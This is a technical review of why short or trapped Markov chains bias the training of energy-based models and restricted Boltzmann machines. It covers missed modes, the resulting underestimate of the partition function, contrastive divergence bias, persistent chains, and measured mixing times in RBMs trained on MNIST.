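Bengio and Delalleau found that, in RBMs small enough for exact calculation, only a small fraction of the components of the contrastive divergence update had the wrong sign. In *Training RBMs Based on the Signs of the CD Approximation*, Fischer and Igel (2011) therefore tried resilient backpropagation, an optimiser that uses only the signs. With exact gradients it quickly learned good models of all four of their small artificial data sets, but with contrastive divergence and the default settings it did not. On the largest set, which has 768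 distinct patterns, the log-likelihood rose and then fell with CD-1, and got stuck at a poor level with CD-100. A lower limit on the step size fixed the problem on two of the four data sets, but on the other two the log-likelihood still diverged.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of missed modes, because short chains also cause other errors. Sampling noise caused some of the stagnation, which disappeared when Fischer and Igel used the expected CD-1 update instead of a sampled one. The experiments still show that a low rate of wrong signs is not enough for successful training, possibly because a wrong sign caused by a missed mode persists from update to update and its effect accumulates, whereas errors from noise tend to cancel.

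### Missed modes with and without data

The estimate f_D − f_S is itself the exact gradient of a different objective. Let Z_S be the sum of exp(−E(x)) over the states in S only, which equals ωZ. As long as S stays the same, f_S is the derivative of ln Z_S, so the training loop climbs

L_S = −⟨E⟩_data − ln Z_S = L − ln ω

where L is the true log-likelihood per data point. The extra term −ln ω grows as ω shrinks. It therefore rewards any change that moves probability out of the covered modes and into the missed ones.

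How training proceeds depends on whether the missed mode matches data. The simplest case is again an energy with a separate adjustable entry for each state. The derivative of L_S with respect to E(x) is then p(x)/ω − p_data(x) for a state in S and −p_data(x) for a state in a missed mode.

If the missed mode is spurious, p_data(x) is zero there and the mode's energies never change. Training continues until the model restricted to S reproduces the data exactly. The samples then match the data and the estimated gradient is zero, but a share 1 − ω of the model's probability lies where there is no data.

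If the missed mode does contain data, the positive phase lowers its energies at every update and nothing raises them. If 30% of the data lie in the mode, each lowering of all its energies by 1 raises L_S by 0.3, without limit. In the true likelihood, ln Z would rise too, and the gain would stop once the mode held 30% of the probability.

Real models share parameters between states, so updates also change the energy of a spurious mode that no chain visits. Let f_S, f_M and f_D now be lists of averages with one entry per parameter, and let η be a small learning rate. The correct update changes the log-odds of the missed mode against S by

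η (f_M − f_S)·(f_D − f_S) − η (1 − ω) ‖f_M − f_S‖²

The first term is a side effect of fitting the covered modes to the data, and it can have either sign. The second always shrinks the missed mode, in proportion to its mass. Training with the trapped chains omits the second term, so a spurious mode shrinks only if the first term is negative. In the numerical example, the first term is +0.07η and the omitted second term is −0.196η, so the mode grows when it should shrink.

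The starting points of the chains influence which kind of mode they miss. Contrastive divergence starts chains at the data, so the modes it misses are mostly spurious. Lecture notes by Kang present persistent chains as a way to solve this problem. Persistent chains can move away from the data and find spurious modes, but they can also leave a mode that matches data and fail to return. *Efficient Stochastic Optimisation via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) trains an energy-based model with 20,000 stored chain states and warns of this risk, since chains can get trapped in deep local minima and stop exploring the rest of the distribution.

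### The shortfall in the partition function

A missed mode also distorts any attempt to check the model by computing its likelihood, because that requires Z. Importance sampling estimates Z by averaging exp(−E(x))/q(x) over samples from a distribution q. If q covers only S, then, as Xu proves, the average converges to

Σ q(x) · exp(−E(x))/q(x) = Σ exp(−E(x)) = ωZ, with both sums over S

The estimate is ω times the true Z, so using it in −E(x) − ln Z gives a value that is too large by −ln ω for every x, the same amount by which L_S exceeds L. The resulting probabilities add up to 1/ω instead of 1.

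| Mass covered, ω | Log-likelihood overstated by | Sum of the computed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 nats | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 nats | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 nats | 10 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 nats | 100 |

(A nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms.)

Nicoli and colleagues observed such a shortfall in a model from physics. The model assigns a number to each site of a grid, and its energy stays the same when every number changes sign, so at strong coupling it has two equally probable modes. On a 16 × 8 grid, a flow that was not designed to have this symmetry learned only one of them. By their estimate, it covered about half of the probability over a range of strong couplings. Losing half of Z lowers ln Z by 0.69, which is only about 0.005 for each of the 128 sites.

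An error of this size is easy to overlook because the likelihood depends so little on such proportions. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) illustrates this with the mixture 0.01p + 0.99q, where p is a good model and q is a bad one, such as white noise. Samples from the mixture are noise 99% of the time, but its log-likelihood is at most ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats lower than p's, because it gives every image at least a hundredth of the probability that p does. On colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats.

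The same argument applies to an energy-based model with spurious modes. If the model fits the data perfectly within S but places 99% of its probability in spurious modes, its true log-likelihood is 4.61 nats below the best possible value. An estimate from chains confined to S would not include this loss. An exact calculation would, but the loss would be hard to notice because it is only 0.0015 nats per value for an image with 3,072 colour values. A factor of 100 in probability changes the log-likelihood by a small constant, while ordinary differences between models add up over the dimensions of the data.

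Whether this insensitivity matters depends partly on what the model is for. Theis and colleagues point out that the mixture may still work well for filling in missing pixels or classifying images. For a real image, p(x) is so much larger than q(x) that the good component dominates the prediction despite its weight of 1%. Spurious modes far from the data therefore harm a model's samples much more than its predictions about real inputs.

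The shortfall in Z comes entirely from support loss. If q puts some probability on every mode, the average of exp(−E(x))/q(x) converges to the full Z, even if the proportions are wrong. Xu concludes that comparing estimates of Z cannot detect weight misallocation, however much computation is used. But the gradient depends on the proportions. If mode j has mass pⱼ, a share cⱼ of the chains and an average fⱼ, the error in the negative phase is Σⱼ (cⱼ − pⱼ) fⱼ. The earlier formula is the special case in which cⱼ is zero for missed modes and pⱼ/ω for the others.

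### Two Gaussians with one weight to learn

Carbone, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Training of Energy-Based Models Using Jarzynski Equality*, analyse wrong proportions in a model with a single parameter, as motivation for an algorithm that reweights the chains. The energy on the real line is

E(x) = −ln( exp(−(x − a)²/2) + exp(−z − (x − b)²/2) )

The model is a mixture of two Gaussians of width 1, with known centres a and b that lie 10 apart. Training has to learn only z, which sets the mass of the second mode:

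q(z) = e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The derivative ∂E/∂z at x is the probability that x came from the second Gaussian. It is almost exactly 0 near a and almost exactly 1 near b. At z = 0, Carbone and colleagues bound the deviation within 4 units of either centre by e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. Averaging ∂E/∂z therefore amounts to counting the share of points in the second mode. If d is that share among the data, gradient ascent on the likelihood with exact averages follows

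dz/dt ≈ q(z) − d

where t measures training time, in units of the learning rate times the number of updates. Suppose 30% of the data lie in the second mode and training starts at z = 0, where the model gives each mode half of the probability. The initial slope is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. As z rises, q(z) falls, and training stops at z = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, where q(z) = 0.3.

With chains in place of exact averages, the share c of chains in the second mode replaces q(z):

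dz/dt ≈ c − d

At z = 0 the barrier between the modes is about 11.8, and a Langevin chain takes about 220,000 time units on average to cross it. Over any shorter run, c stays close to its starting value.

**Chains restarted at the data.** Contrastive divergence starts 30% of the chains in the second mode, and they are still there when the negative phase is computed. So c = d = 0.3, and the gradient is zero at z = 0, at the correct z = 0.85 and at any other moderate value. This happens because, as in the earlier mixture of two Gaussians, the slope that moves the chains does not depend on the weight. Training therefore leaves z at its starting value, and the model keeps its 50–50 split. Persistent chains that start at the full set of data points and never cross between modes fail in the same way.

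When persistent chains start from the model, half begin in each mode. If none cross, c stays at 0.5 and dz/dt stays at 0.2. The parameter reaches the correct value of 0.85 after about 4.2 units of training time, then keeps rising at the same rate. From then on, the true gradient is negative, so the estimate has the wrong sign. The second mode holds 12% of the probability at t = 10, 0.7% at t = 25 and 0.005% at t = 50, although it contains 30% of the data and half of the chains.

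The likelihood responds slowly here too. At t = 25, when the model has almost lost a mode with 30% of the data, the average log-likelihood is only about 0.9 nats below its maximum.

Starting persistent chains at data points prevents the model from losing a mode only if the share of chains in each mode exactly matches the share of data there. With 100 chains started at randomly chosen data points, the share of chains in the second mode typically differs from 30% by about 4.6 percentage points. The model then drifts towards losing one of the two modes, determined by chance, at about a quarter of the speed in the example.

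Carbone and colleagues also trained a mixture in 50 dimensions with the centres unknown as well. Contrastive divergence and persistent chains both located the two centres accurately. Contrastive divergence gave a biased weight, and the distance between model and data stopped falling. With persistent chains, the model lost a mode, and the distance fell at first and then rose again. The two centres started close together, so the chains could divide between the modes while the barrier was still low. Once the centres had moved apart, the chains could no longer redistribute between the modes as the weight changed.

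### When the trapped chains escape

The drift cannot continue forever, because it also lowers the barrier that holds the chains. The top of the barrier lies near the point where the two terms in the energy are equal, at a distance of 5 − z/10 from b. This point moves towards b as z grows. The height of the barrier out of the second mode is a little less than ½(5 − z/10)². Integrating over the shape of the barrier gives the mean time for a chain to leave.

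| z | Model's mass in the second mode | Barrier out of it | Mean time to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.8 | about 220,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 7.3 | about 2,600 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.9 | about 100 |
| 30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.5 | about 11 |

At z ≈ 44 the local minimum at b disappears, and every remaining chain moves towards a. At a constant drift of 0.2, z would take about 220 units of training time to reach that value.

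Noise moves many of the chains out of the second mode before that. The drift reverses when c falls below 0.3, which happens once 40% of the chains in the second mode have left it. If the chains run for one time unit per unit of training time, this occurs at z ≈ 21, when the model assigns the second mode less than a billionth of the probability. If they run 100 times as long for the same amount of training, the drift still doesn't reverse until z ≈ 8, where the mode's mass is about 0.03%. Extra sampling reduces the overshoot in z only modestly because the escape time depends exponentially on the barrier.

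After the reversal, chains continue to leave the second mode, and c falls well below 0.3. z then drifts down at a speed of up to 0.3, passes 0.85 again, and continues until the first mode has lost nearly all of its mass and its chains leave in turn. Carbone and colleagues saw such cycles in 50 dimensions when they trained with persistent chains and a high learning rate. They doubt that the oscillation matters for real applications, since most training runs end too soon for it to appear. If a run stops during the first drift, the model has lost one mode, but the chains still sample both.

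## Theory of the bias left by chains that are too short

The formula for a missed mode assumes that chains never cross between modes and that they sample perfectly within them. Chains of a fixed length k usually meet neither assumption, because a few cross and the others may not have settled even within their own mode. Expanding the chain's distribution in eigenvectors gives a single expression for the whole error.

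### The distribution after k steps

Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, write the distribution of a chain after k steps as the model's distribution p plus a sum of error terms:

p_k(x) = p(x) + Σ_α c_α exp(−k|λ_α|) u_α(x)

Each u_α is an eigenvector of the matrix that governs the chain. Its entries add up to zero, so it describes a transfer of probability from some states to others. The eigenvalue λ_α determines how fast the term decays, and the coefficient c_α depends only on where the chains start. The formula treats k as continuous; for discrete steps, exp(−k|λ_α|) becomes λ_α^k, with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. The expansion holds for any chain that satisfies detailed balance and can reach every state from every other.

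The earlier pair of correlated binary variables has a single slow term. With ε = 10⁻⁴, its eigenvalue is about 0.9996, so the error in the split of probability between the two modes takes about 1,730 sweeps to halve.

More modes produce more slow terms, but only about as many as there are modes. *Efficiently learning and sampling multimodal distributions with data-based initialization* (Koehler, Lee and Vuong, 2024) proves this for a mixture of m components. Suppose a chain run on any one component alone would lose its errors at a rate of at least a. Then at most m eigenvalues of the full chain correspond to rates below a. One of these belongs to the stationary distribution, which doesn't decay, so there are at most m − 1 slow error terms. When the components are far apart, these terms describe exchanges of probability between them.

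A slow term causes no error if its coefficient is zero. If the right share of chains starts in each mode, the chains therefore need to run only long enough to settle within their modes.

### The biased gradient and where training stops

Let f again stand for −∂E/∂θ, and write ⟨f⟩_k for its average over chains after k steps. The gradient estimate is then

⟨f⟩_data − ⟨f⟩_k = ∂L/∂θ − Σ_α c_α exp(−k|λ_α|) Σₓ f(x) u_α(x)

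The last sum is the bias. It depends on the starting distribution, the number of steps and the current parameters, and averaging over more chains does not reduce it.

Training converges where the gradient estimate is zero for every parameter, which means that ⟨f⟩_k = ⟨f⟩_data. Agoritsas and colleagues state as a theorem that the model then reproduces the data's averages of f if one samples it with the same starting distribution, update rules and number of steps as in training. For an RBM, these are the averages of hᵢvⱼ and of the single units. Running the chains for k′ steps instead multiplies each error term by exp(−(k′ − k)|λ_α|), so the averages move away from the data's. As k′ grows, they approach the averages under the model's actual distribution, which can be very different from the data's if k was much smaller than the mixing time.

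A second theorem covers training that stops before it converges. Averages over the samples after k sampling steps then differ from the data's averages by exactly the remaining gradient. If that gradient is small enough, for any one average some other number of sampling steps matches the data exactly, and that number approaches k as training converges.

The theorems cover only the averages of f, which are the quantities that the model's parameters control. Two distributions can agree on all of these averages and still differ in other properties. Agoritsas and colleagues note that for those other properties, the bias from short chains can add to the error from the model's limited flexibility or cancel it.

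Contrastive divergence satisfies the theorem, but this is of little use for generating data, because its chains start from the data and a few steps change each example only slightly.

### A Gaussian model with short chains

Agoritsas and colleagues solve a Gaussian model exactly. It has only one mode, so the example separates the effect of short chains from that of missed modes. In one dimension the energy is E(x) = ½Jx², and the model has variance 1/J. If the data have variance c, the correct value is J = 1/c. Langevin dynamics that start with variance s have, after sampling time k, the variance

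V(k) = s exp(−2Jk) + (1 − exp(−2Jk))/J

Training raises J when V(k) is larger than c and lowers it when V(k) is smaller, so J settles where V(k) = c. For data of variance 4 and starting points of variance 1, solving this equation gives the following values.

| Sampling time k | J after training | Variance of samples at time k | Variance of the model, 1/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.21 | 4 | none, because Z is infinite |
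| 2 | 0.096 | 4 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 0.231 | 4 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 0.249 | 4 | 4.02 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |

In every row, the samples used in training have the right variance. With k = 2, the chains have too little time to spread from variance 1 to variance 4 under the correct energy, so training flattens the energy until they spread fast enough. Sampling the same model for a time of 10 already gives a variance of about 9.

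With k = 1, even a completely flat energy is not enough. At J = 0 the chains diffuse freely and reach a variance of s + 2k, which here is 3. A positive J exists only if s + 2k is greater than c, and this gives the minimum sampling time in the theorem of Agoritsas and colleagues:

k > (c − s)/2

Below it, J becomes negative. The energy then falls without limit as the distance from zero grows, the integral for Z diverges, and the model no longer defines a probability distribution.

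In several dimensions the same calculation applies to each principal direction of the data, and the widest directions need the longest chains. Short chains also slow training, because the samples change less when J changes. The k that minimizes total computation is therefore a compromise between the computation per update and the number of updates. Agoritsas and colleagues reach the same conclusions for a Boltzmann machine with weak couplings, where the equations are nearly the same.

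### Numerical tests

Agoritsas and colleagues tested the theory on two models they could not solve exactly. One was a convolutional network, which they trained as an energy function on CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs, using 150 Langevin steps from random starts. They then generated images with different numbers of steps and scored them with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a trained classifier extracts from generated and real images. The score was best at 150 steps, the number used in training, and longer sampling made the images worse.

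The second test used data from a known energy, so the researchers could also check the learned parameters. They drew configurations of binary spins on a 7 × 7 grid from an Ising model, in which neighbouring spins tend to align, and trained a Boltzmann machine on them using chains with random starts. For a model trained with k = 5, the error in the pairwise correlations had a sharp minimum at five sampling steps. Samples from a model trained with k = 1 were as good as those from one trained with k = 50, provided that each model was sampled for the same number of steps as in training. The same was true of fourth-order correlations, which the gradient does not match directly.

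However, the learned couplings were very poor with k = 1 and improved with longer chains, so good samples at the training length are not evidence that the energy function is right. Agoritsas and colleagues found that models trained with two or more steps still captured useful information about the couplings. They expect the bias to be most serious for multimodal data, where mixing takes too long to fix the problem by simply running longer chains.

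### Earlier analyses of contrastive divergence

Researchers studied the bias of contrastive divergence long before this general treatment. Hinton originally argued that the method roughly follows the gradient of a difference between two divergences, ignoring a term that is hard to compute. In *On Contrastive Divergence Learning*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton (2005) compared its fixed points with those of maximum likelihood. They found that the two generally differ, but typically by very little, and suggested training with contrastive divergence first and finishing with a slower, more accurate method.

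If the model can represent the data distribution exactly, the correct solution is always a fixed point of contrastive divergence. Chains that start from the stationary distribution stay in it, so the expected update is zero for any k. In the Gaussian example, setting s = c gives J = 1/c even for very short chains. But there can be other fixed points. In the earlier mixture of two Gaussians, contrastive divergence left the weight at its starting value.

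Bengio and Delalleau (2009), in *Justifying and Generalizing Contrastive Divergence*, expanded the likelihood gradient along a Gibbs chain. The part that CD-k omits has a simple form. Since ∂ ln p(x)/∂θ = f(x) − ⟨f⟩_model,

∂L/∂θ = (⟨f⟩_data − ⟨f⟩_k) + ⟨∂ ln p/∂θ⟩_k

The bracket is the CD-k update. The last term is the gradient obtained by treating the chains' final states as data, and it goes to zero as k grows. But if the chains are stuck in some of the modes, this term equals the missed-mode error and stays almost constant over any practical range of k.

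In *Bounding the Bias of Contrastive Divergence Learning* (2011), Fischer and Igel proved a limit on the size of this term. For an RBM with m visible and n hidden units, it is at most

D · (1 − exp(−(m + n)Δ))^k

where D is the total variation distance between the data and the model, and Δ is the largest change in energy that switching a single unit can cause. The bound correctly shows that the bias shrinks with more steps and grows with larger weights, but it is far too loose to estimate the bias of a real model. For 10 visible and 10 hidden units with Δ = 1, it takes about 340 million steps to halve.

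Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, proved that the CD-1 update for RBMs is not the gradient of any function. In a gradient, the rate at which the component for parameter i changes with parameter j equals the rate at which the component for j changes with i. The CD-1 update lacks this symmetry, so training does not follow the gradient of any objective, and convergence is not automatic. They constructed an artificial regularisation term that makes training cycle forever. They also proved that a fixed point exists for a large class of regularisers, although training may not reach it.

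The size of the weights also matters in practice. With all weights at zero, the visible units are independent and one Gibbs step produces an exact sample, so CD-1 gives the exact gradient. Tieleman trained RBMs on unlimited artificial images, where overfitting is not a concern, and still found that every method worked best with some weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The best strength was about 3 × 10⁻⁴ for CD-1, 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for CD-10 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for persistent chains. Tieleman argues that smaller weights make the chains mix faster, which helps most when the sampler is weakest.

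### When persistent chains keep up

Persistent chains keep the progress they make from one update to the next, so their error depends on how fast the model changes. Let q be the model's share of one mode and c the share of chains there. Suppose that each sampling step removes a small fraction r of the gap between c and q, and that each update runs k steps and then changes q by δ. The gap settles where the steps remove as much as the update adds:

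gap ≈ δ/(kr)

In the two-variable example, r is about 0.0004. To keep the gap below one percentage point with one sweep per update, q may change by at most 4 × 10⁻⁶ per update. Moving the mode's share from 50% to 30% would then take 50,000 updates. With 100 sweeps per update, it would take 500 updates but the same total number of sweeps. The parameters must therefore move slowly compared with mixing, which usually becomes harder to achieve during training because growing weights reduce r. Tieleman lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over each run.

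The calculation treats r as a property of a fixed energy, but the updates also act on the energy under the chains. The negative phase lowers the probability of the states where the chains are. In an RBM with N chains and learning rate η, a chain at state x′ raises the energy of state x at each update by

(η/N) · f(x)·f(x′)

The product f(x)·f(x′) is the number of units, plus the number of connected pairs of units, that are on in both states. If a chain has 100 visible and 50 hidden units on, the product is 5,150 for its own state and 1,325 for a state that shares half of the active units in each layer. With η = 0.001 and N = 100, each update therefore raises the energy of the chain's own state by about 0.04 relative to the other state. If the chain stays in its state and the data affect both states equally, about 260 updates remove a barrier of 10.

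The positive phase instead lowers the energy of states that resemble the data. So overall, training raises the energy of a mode that holds a larger share of the chains than of the data, and lowers it when the mode holds a smaller share. This can push chains out of a spurious mode much sooner than expected from the mixing time. It probably helps explain why, in Tieleman's preliminary experiments, persistent chains could work well at learning rates much larger than the theory allows.

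However, the chains then move between modes because the model is temporarily wrong. In the mixture of two Gaussians, they left the overfilled mode only after the model had reduced that mode's mass to almost nothing. Once training stops, the energy function no longer changes and crossings become rare again.

### The spherical Boltzmann machine

In *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026) solve a model in which the weights and a persistent chain evolve together. A state x is a list of N numbers whose squares add up to N, so it lies on a sphere. The energy is −½xᵀWx, where W is a symmetric matrix of weights. Since x and −x have the same energy, a W with one dominant eigenvector gives the model two opposite modes.

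The weights follow the likelihood gradient with weight decay and some noise, but the negative phase uses the current state x(t) of a single chain. That chain follows Langevin dynamics at a rate ν, which represents the number of sampling steps per update. Integrating the equation for the weights gives W as a sum of three parts: noise, a term that grows towards the data's covariance, and

−(K/2) ∫ exp(−γ(t − u)/2) x(u)x(u)ᵀ/N du

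where K is the number of training examples and γ the strength of the weight decay. This integral raises the energy around every place the chain has been, and the effect of each visit fades over a time of about 2/γ.

Tulinski and colleagues use methods from statistical physics to derive equations for the limit of large N, and check them against simulations. Early in training, the data term dominates and W acquires the data's main directions whatever the sampling rate ν. If ν is below a critical value, the chain never aligns with the data in the long run, although the weights already contain the right direction. The result also assumes that the chain starts with a small overlap with the data. From a random start, the chain can take much longer to find the right direction, and the time grows with N.

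Even above the critical rate, slow sampling makes the leading eigenvalue of W overshoot its correct value and then slowly return, because little offsets the data term until the chain aligns with the data. The distance between the model and the true source of the data falls almost to the level of well-sampled training, then rises and settles higher. Stopping early therefore helps when sampling is slow, but has no benefit in the limit of perfect sampling.

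Tulinski and colleagues looked for this overshoot in a Potts model, a Boltzmann machine in which each site takes one of several values. They trained on artificial protein sequences of 27 sites, with 20 possible amino acids at each. Training used persistent chains and ran for 5,000 parameter updates, and they varied the number of single-site Gibbs updates per parameter update.

| Chains | Site updates per parameter update | Largest eigenvalue of the couplings |
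|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About 19.5 |
| 1 | 81 or more (at least three sweeps) | About 12.4 |
| 64 or more | 1 | About 12.5 |

With one chain and one site update, the eigenvalue overshot by about 57%, and the chain varied about a third less than the data along the data's main directions. On real sequences of the SH3 protein domain, the overshoot was larger, by a factor of 3.6, but it disappeared with only about 10 to 16 site updates on 48 sites.

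Using more chains also removed the overshoot. Tulinski and colleagues attribute this to averaging out the noise of a single chain. Typical training runs on such data use about 500 chains, and these runs showed no visible sign of the problem. But the experiment does not test high barriers. A few sweeps were enough to remove the bias, so moving between important modes cannot have taken long. If all 500 chains were stuck in the same modes, averaging them would give the same error with less noise.

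### Guarantees for chains that start at the data

The eigenvector expansion also explains how short chains can sample a multimodal distribution correctly. Koehler and colleagues prove that chains can do so if they start at independent samples from that distribution. Their theorem makes the following assumptions.

- The chain satisfies detailed balance, and all but m of its eigenvalues have a decay rate of at least a. A mixture of m components that each mix well satisfies this.
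- From almost any starting sample, a short time t₀ is enough to bring the chain's χ² divergence from the target π below some number R. This divergence is the average under π of (μ/π − 1)², where μ is the chain's distribution.
- The number of starting samples is of order (m/ε²) ln(m/δ).

After a further time of (1/a) ln(2R/ε²), the total variation distance to π is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of samples. The expression for this time has no term for the barriers between the components.

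The proof uses the slow eigenfunctions, which are nearly constant within each mode when the modes are well separated. Each has mean 0 and mean square 1 under π, so its average over n independent samples from π is typically about 1/√n in size. This average is the coefficient of the corresponding slow term, so the slow terms are small from the start, and the fast terms decay within the time allowed. If two modes hold 70% and 30% of the mass, 1,000 samples typically match that split to within 1.4 percentage points, and the chains only need to mix within each mode.

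Starting one chain at each mode would not be enough to sample the whole distribution. *Sampling Multimodal Distributions with the Vanilla Score* (Koehler and Vuong, 2023) gives the example of two equally weighted Gaussians in d dimensions with the same centre but variances 1 and 2. In high dimensions, almost all of their mass lies in thin shells of radius √d and √(2d). A chain started at the shared centre, which is the mixture's only mode, quickly fills the inner shell but needs time exponential in d to reach the outer one. If chains start from samples of the mixture instead, about half start in each shell.

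Koehler and Vuong also proved an earlier version of the theorem for energies learned from data. It requires the slope of the learned energy to be accurate on average over the true distribution and the chains to stop after a limited time. In a one-dimensional experiment, they started Langevin dynamics at 40 samples from a mixture of two Gaussians and used a slope learned by a small neural network. The result was accurate after 200 steps but wrong when the dynamics ran to their stationary distribution.

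This accuracy condition allows spurious modes. It averages over the true distribution, which has no weight where there is no data, so the learned energy can have a deep minimum there without violating the condition. Chains that start at the data and stop early enough still produce good samples, even if the model places most of its probability in the spurious mode.

In maximum likelihood training, the negative phase requires samples from the model, but the chains start from the data. Koehler and colleagues allow the two distributions to differ by a total variation distance of at most ε/16. If a spurious mode holds 10% of the model's probability, the distance is at least 0.1, so ε must be at least 1.6. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the theorem then guarantees nothing. Even for a modest accuracy of ε = 0.1, all spurious modes together may hold no more than about 0.6% of the probability.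 The guarantee therefore applies only to a model that already matches the data closely, and it does not ensure that training with these chains will produce one.

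## Training experiments on restricted Boltzmann machines with chains of different lengths

Short chains bias training only if they are short compared with the mixing time, which can rarely be derived from theory for a trained model. Decelle and colleagues therefore measured it in RBMs trained with very different numbers of steps k per update, and tracked how each model's mixing time and sample quality changed during training.

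### Sample quality during long sampling runs

The main experiments used 10,000 black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each RBM had 784 visible and 500 hidden units. Training ran for about 200,000 updates with 500 chains, a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay. Runs with random-start chains used values of k from 10 to 10,000 and took from under an hour to about two days on a graphics card.

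Decelle and colleagues saved copies of each model at many points in training and then sampled from them, again from random starts, in runs of up to almost 200,000 steps. During these runs, they compared 1,000 samples with 1,000 real images. Their measures included the correlations between pixels, the amounts of coarse and fine detail, and how often an image's nearest neighbour came from its own set, real or generated.

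At intermediate stages of training, sample quality levelled off as sampling continued, as expected for chains that reach equilibrium. Later in training, quality peaked after about k sampling steps and then fell, for every k. The theorem of Agoritsas and colleagues explains why the peak came at about k steps. This behaviour appeared after about 1,000 updates with k = 10, and after more than 100,000 with k = 10,000.

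In one model trained with k = 100, the samples after 118 steps were clear digits in reasonable proportions. After nearly 200,000 steps, almost all of them were 1s, whether the chains started from noise or from real images. A model of clothing images similarly produced too many trousers and shoes in long runs.

The energies changed along with the sampled images. After about k steps, the samples had the same average log-probability under the model as the real images, and further sampling made them more probable than the real images. This comparison requires no estimate of Z, which is the same for both sets. Real images were therefore not typical samples of these models, even though the models could generate convincing digits.

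### Two measurements of the mixing time

The first measurement uses the autocorrelation, which compares a chain's state with its own state t steps earlier. Let aⱼ(t) be the probability that pixel j is on, given the hidden units at step t, and let āⱼ be its long-run average. Then

ρ(t) = C(t)/C(0), where C(t) is the average of (aⱼ(t) − āⱼ)(aⱼ(0) − āⱼ) over pixels and chains

This is 1 at the start and approaches 0 as the chain loses all trace of its earlier state. Decelle and colleagues discarded roughly the first 10,000 steps and fitted the decay with A·exp(−t/t_α) to get the relaxation time t_α.

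For the second measurement, they started one set of chains at random states and another at real images. They counted the steps until samples from both sets had the same, constant quality, and this count is the merging time. The test is stricter because chains with very different starting points must reach the same result. They treated t_α as a lower bound on the k needed for equilibrium training and the merging time as a safe upper bound.

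Both times grew throughout training, and each choice of k eventually became too short.

| Steps per update, k | Updates until k was too short |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 1,000 |
| 500 | About 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 100,000 |

The required k rose about a thousandfold while the number of updates rose a hundredfold. To stay in equilibrium, a run would therefore have to lengthen its chains more than in proportion to the number of updates. The largest values of t_α were around 1,000 steps, but late in training even 10,000 steps from a random start were not enough.

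Models trained with short chains mixed so slowly that Decelle and colleagues could not measure t_α reliably. They compared two models after about 40,600 updates, one trained with k = 10 and one with k = 10,000. In the k = 10,000 model, once the chain had run for more than 500 steps, the decay of the autocorrelation no longer depended on how long it had run. In the k = 10 model, the chain changed more slowly the longer it ran, as happens in disordered magnets called spin glasses. Training with short chains had therefore produced a model that was harder to sample.

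### Contrastive divergence and persistent chains

The starting points of the training chains changed the results as much as their length did. A CD-10 model reached a high estimated log-likelihood but generated no digits from random starts, even after 100,000 steps. An Rdm-10 model generated digits within 10 steps despite a much lower log-likelihood. A PCD-10 model had a log-likelihood close to that of models trained with k = 10,000, but it generated digits only after a very long run, and too many of them were 0s.

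A model can have a high likelihood and still produce bad samples, as in the mixture that Theis and colleagues describe. The likelihood estimate may also be wrong. Decelle and colleagues estimated Z by annealed importance sampling, which moves samples from a simple distribution to the model's through intermediate ones and weights the samples along the way. If these samples miss modes, the estimated likelihood tends to be too high. *Investigating Convergence of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Learning* reports that annealed importance sampling completely failed to detect a deteriorating model in some cases. The CD-10 result therefore does not establish that the true likelihood was high.

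Longer chains did not fix contrastive divergence until k, the number of sampling steps per update, was comparable to the relaxation time. In a model trained with k = 100, chains that started at real images stayed close to the original digit for about 3,000 steps, then moved to images that were not digits. Chains that started from noise almost never reached a digit. A model trained with k = 1,000 behaved much better, probably because early in training its chains were long enough to lose their dependence on the starting images.

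A PCD-100 model produced good digits from both kinds of starting state, but needed at least 10,000 steps to produce digits unrelated to that state. Sample quality barely peaked at any particular sampling time, which suggests that the persistent chains stayed near equilibrium during training. This agrees with the argument that they do so if the parameters change slowly.

### Why chains slow down as the model learns

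An RBM usually starts with small weights, so its chains mix almost at once. One can track how it changes during training by writing the weight matrix as a sum of patterns, each with a direction u in the visible layer, a direction ū in the hidden layer and a strength w, called a singular value. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* shows that the first patterns to grow match the data's principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. These patterns grow exponentially at first.

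A short calculation shows how this growth affects the chain. Suppose each unit is on about half of the time. The function σ then has a slope of 1/4, so a small change in a unit's input changes its probability of being on by a quarter as much. If the visible layer deviates from its average by an amount d along u, the hidden layer shifts by (w/4)·d along ū. The next visible layer shifts by a further factor of w/4. One full Gibbs step therefore multiplies the deviation by

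w²/16

| Singular value w | Factor per Gibbs step | Steps to shrink a deviation by a factor of e |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 3.9 | 0.951 | 20 |
| 3.99 | 0.995 | 200 |

At w = 4, small deviations no longer shrink. Above 4, they grow until the units saturate, and the distribution splits into two modes, one on each side of the average. *Cascade of phase transitions* derives the same threshold by mapping the RBM to a model of magnetism, in which w²/16 acts as the inverse temperature. Biases that keep units mostly on or mostly off reduce the slope of σ and so raise the threshold. As expected, the thresholds in the experiments were above 4, at about 4.45 on MNIST and 5.25 on human genetic data.

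In a model of finite size, the relaxation time at the threshold is long but not infinite. To test the prediction, the researchers rescaled MNIST to several resolutions and trained an RBM on each. As predicted, relaxation times rose as the models approached the threshold. Nine further singular values of the MNIST model went through similar transitions, each near w = 4. In a solvable example with two correlated patterns, the model first splits into two modes that represent only what the patterns have in common. Each mode then splits in two, giving four. These transitions occur whether or not the training chains reach equilibrium.

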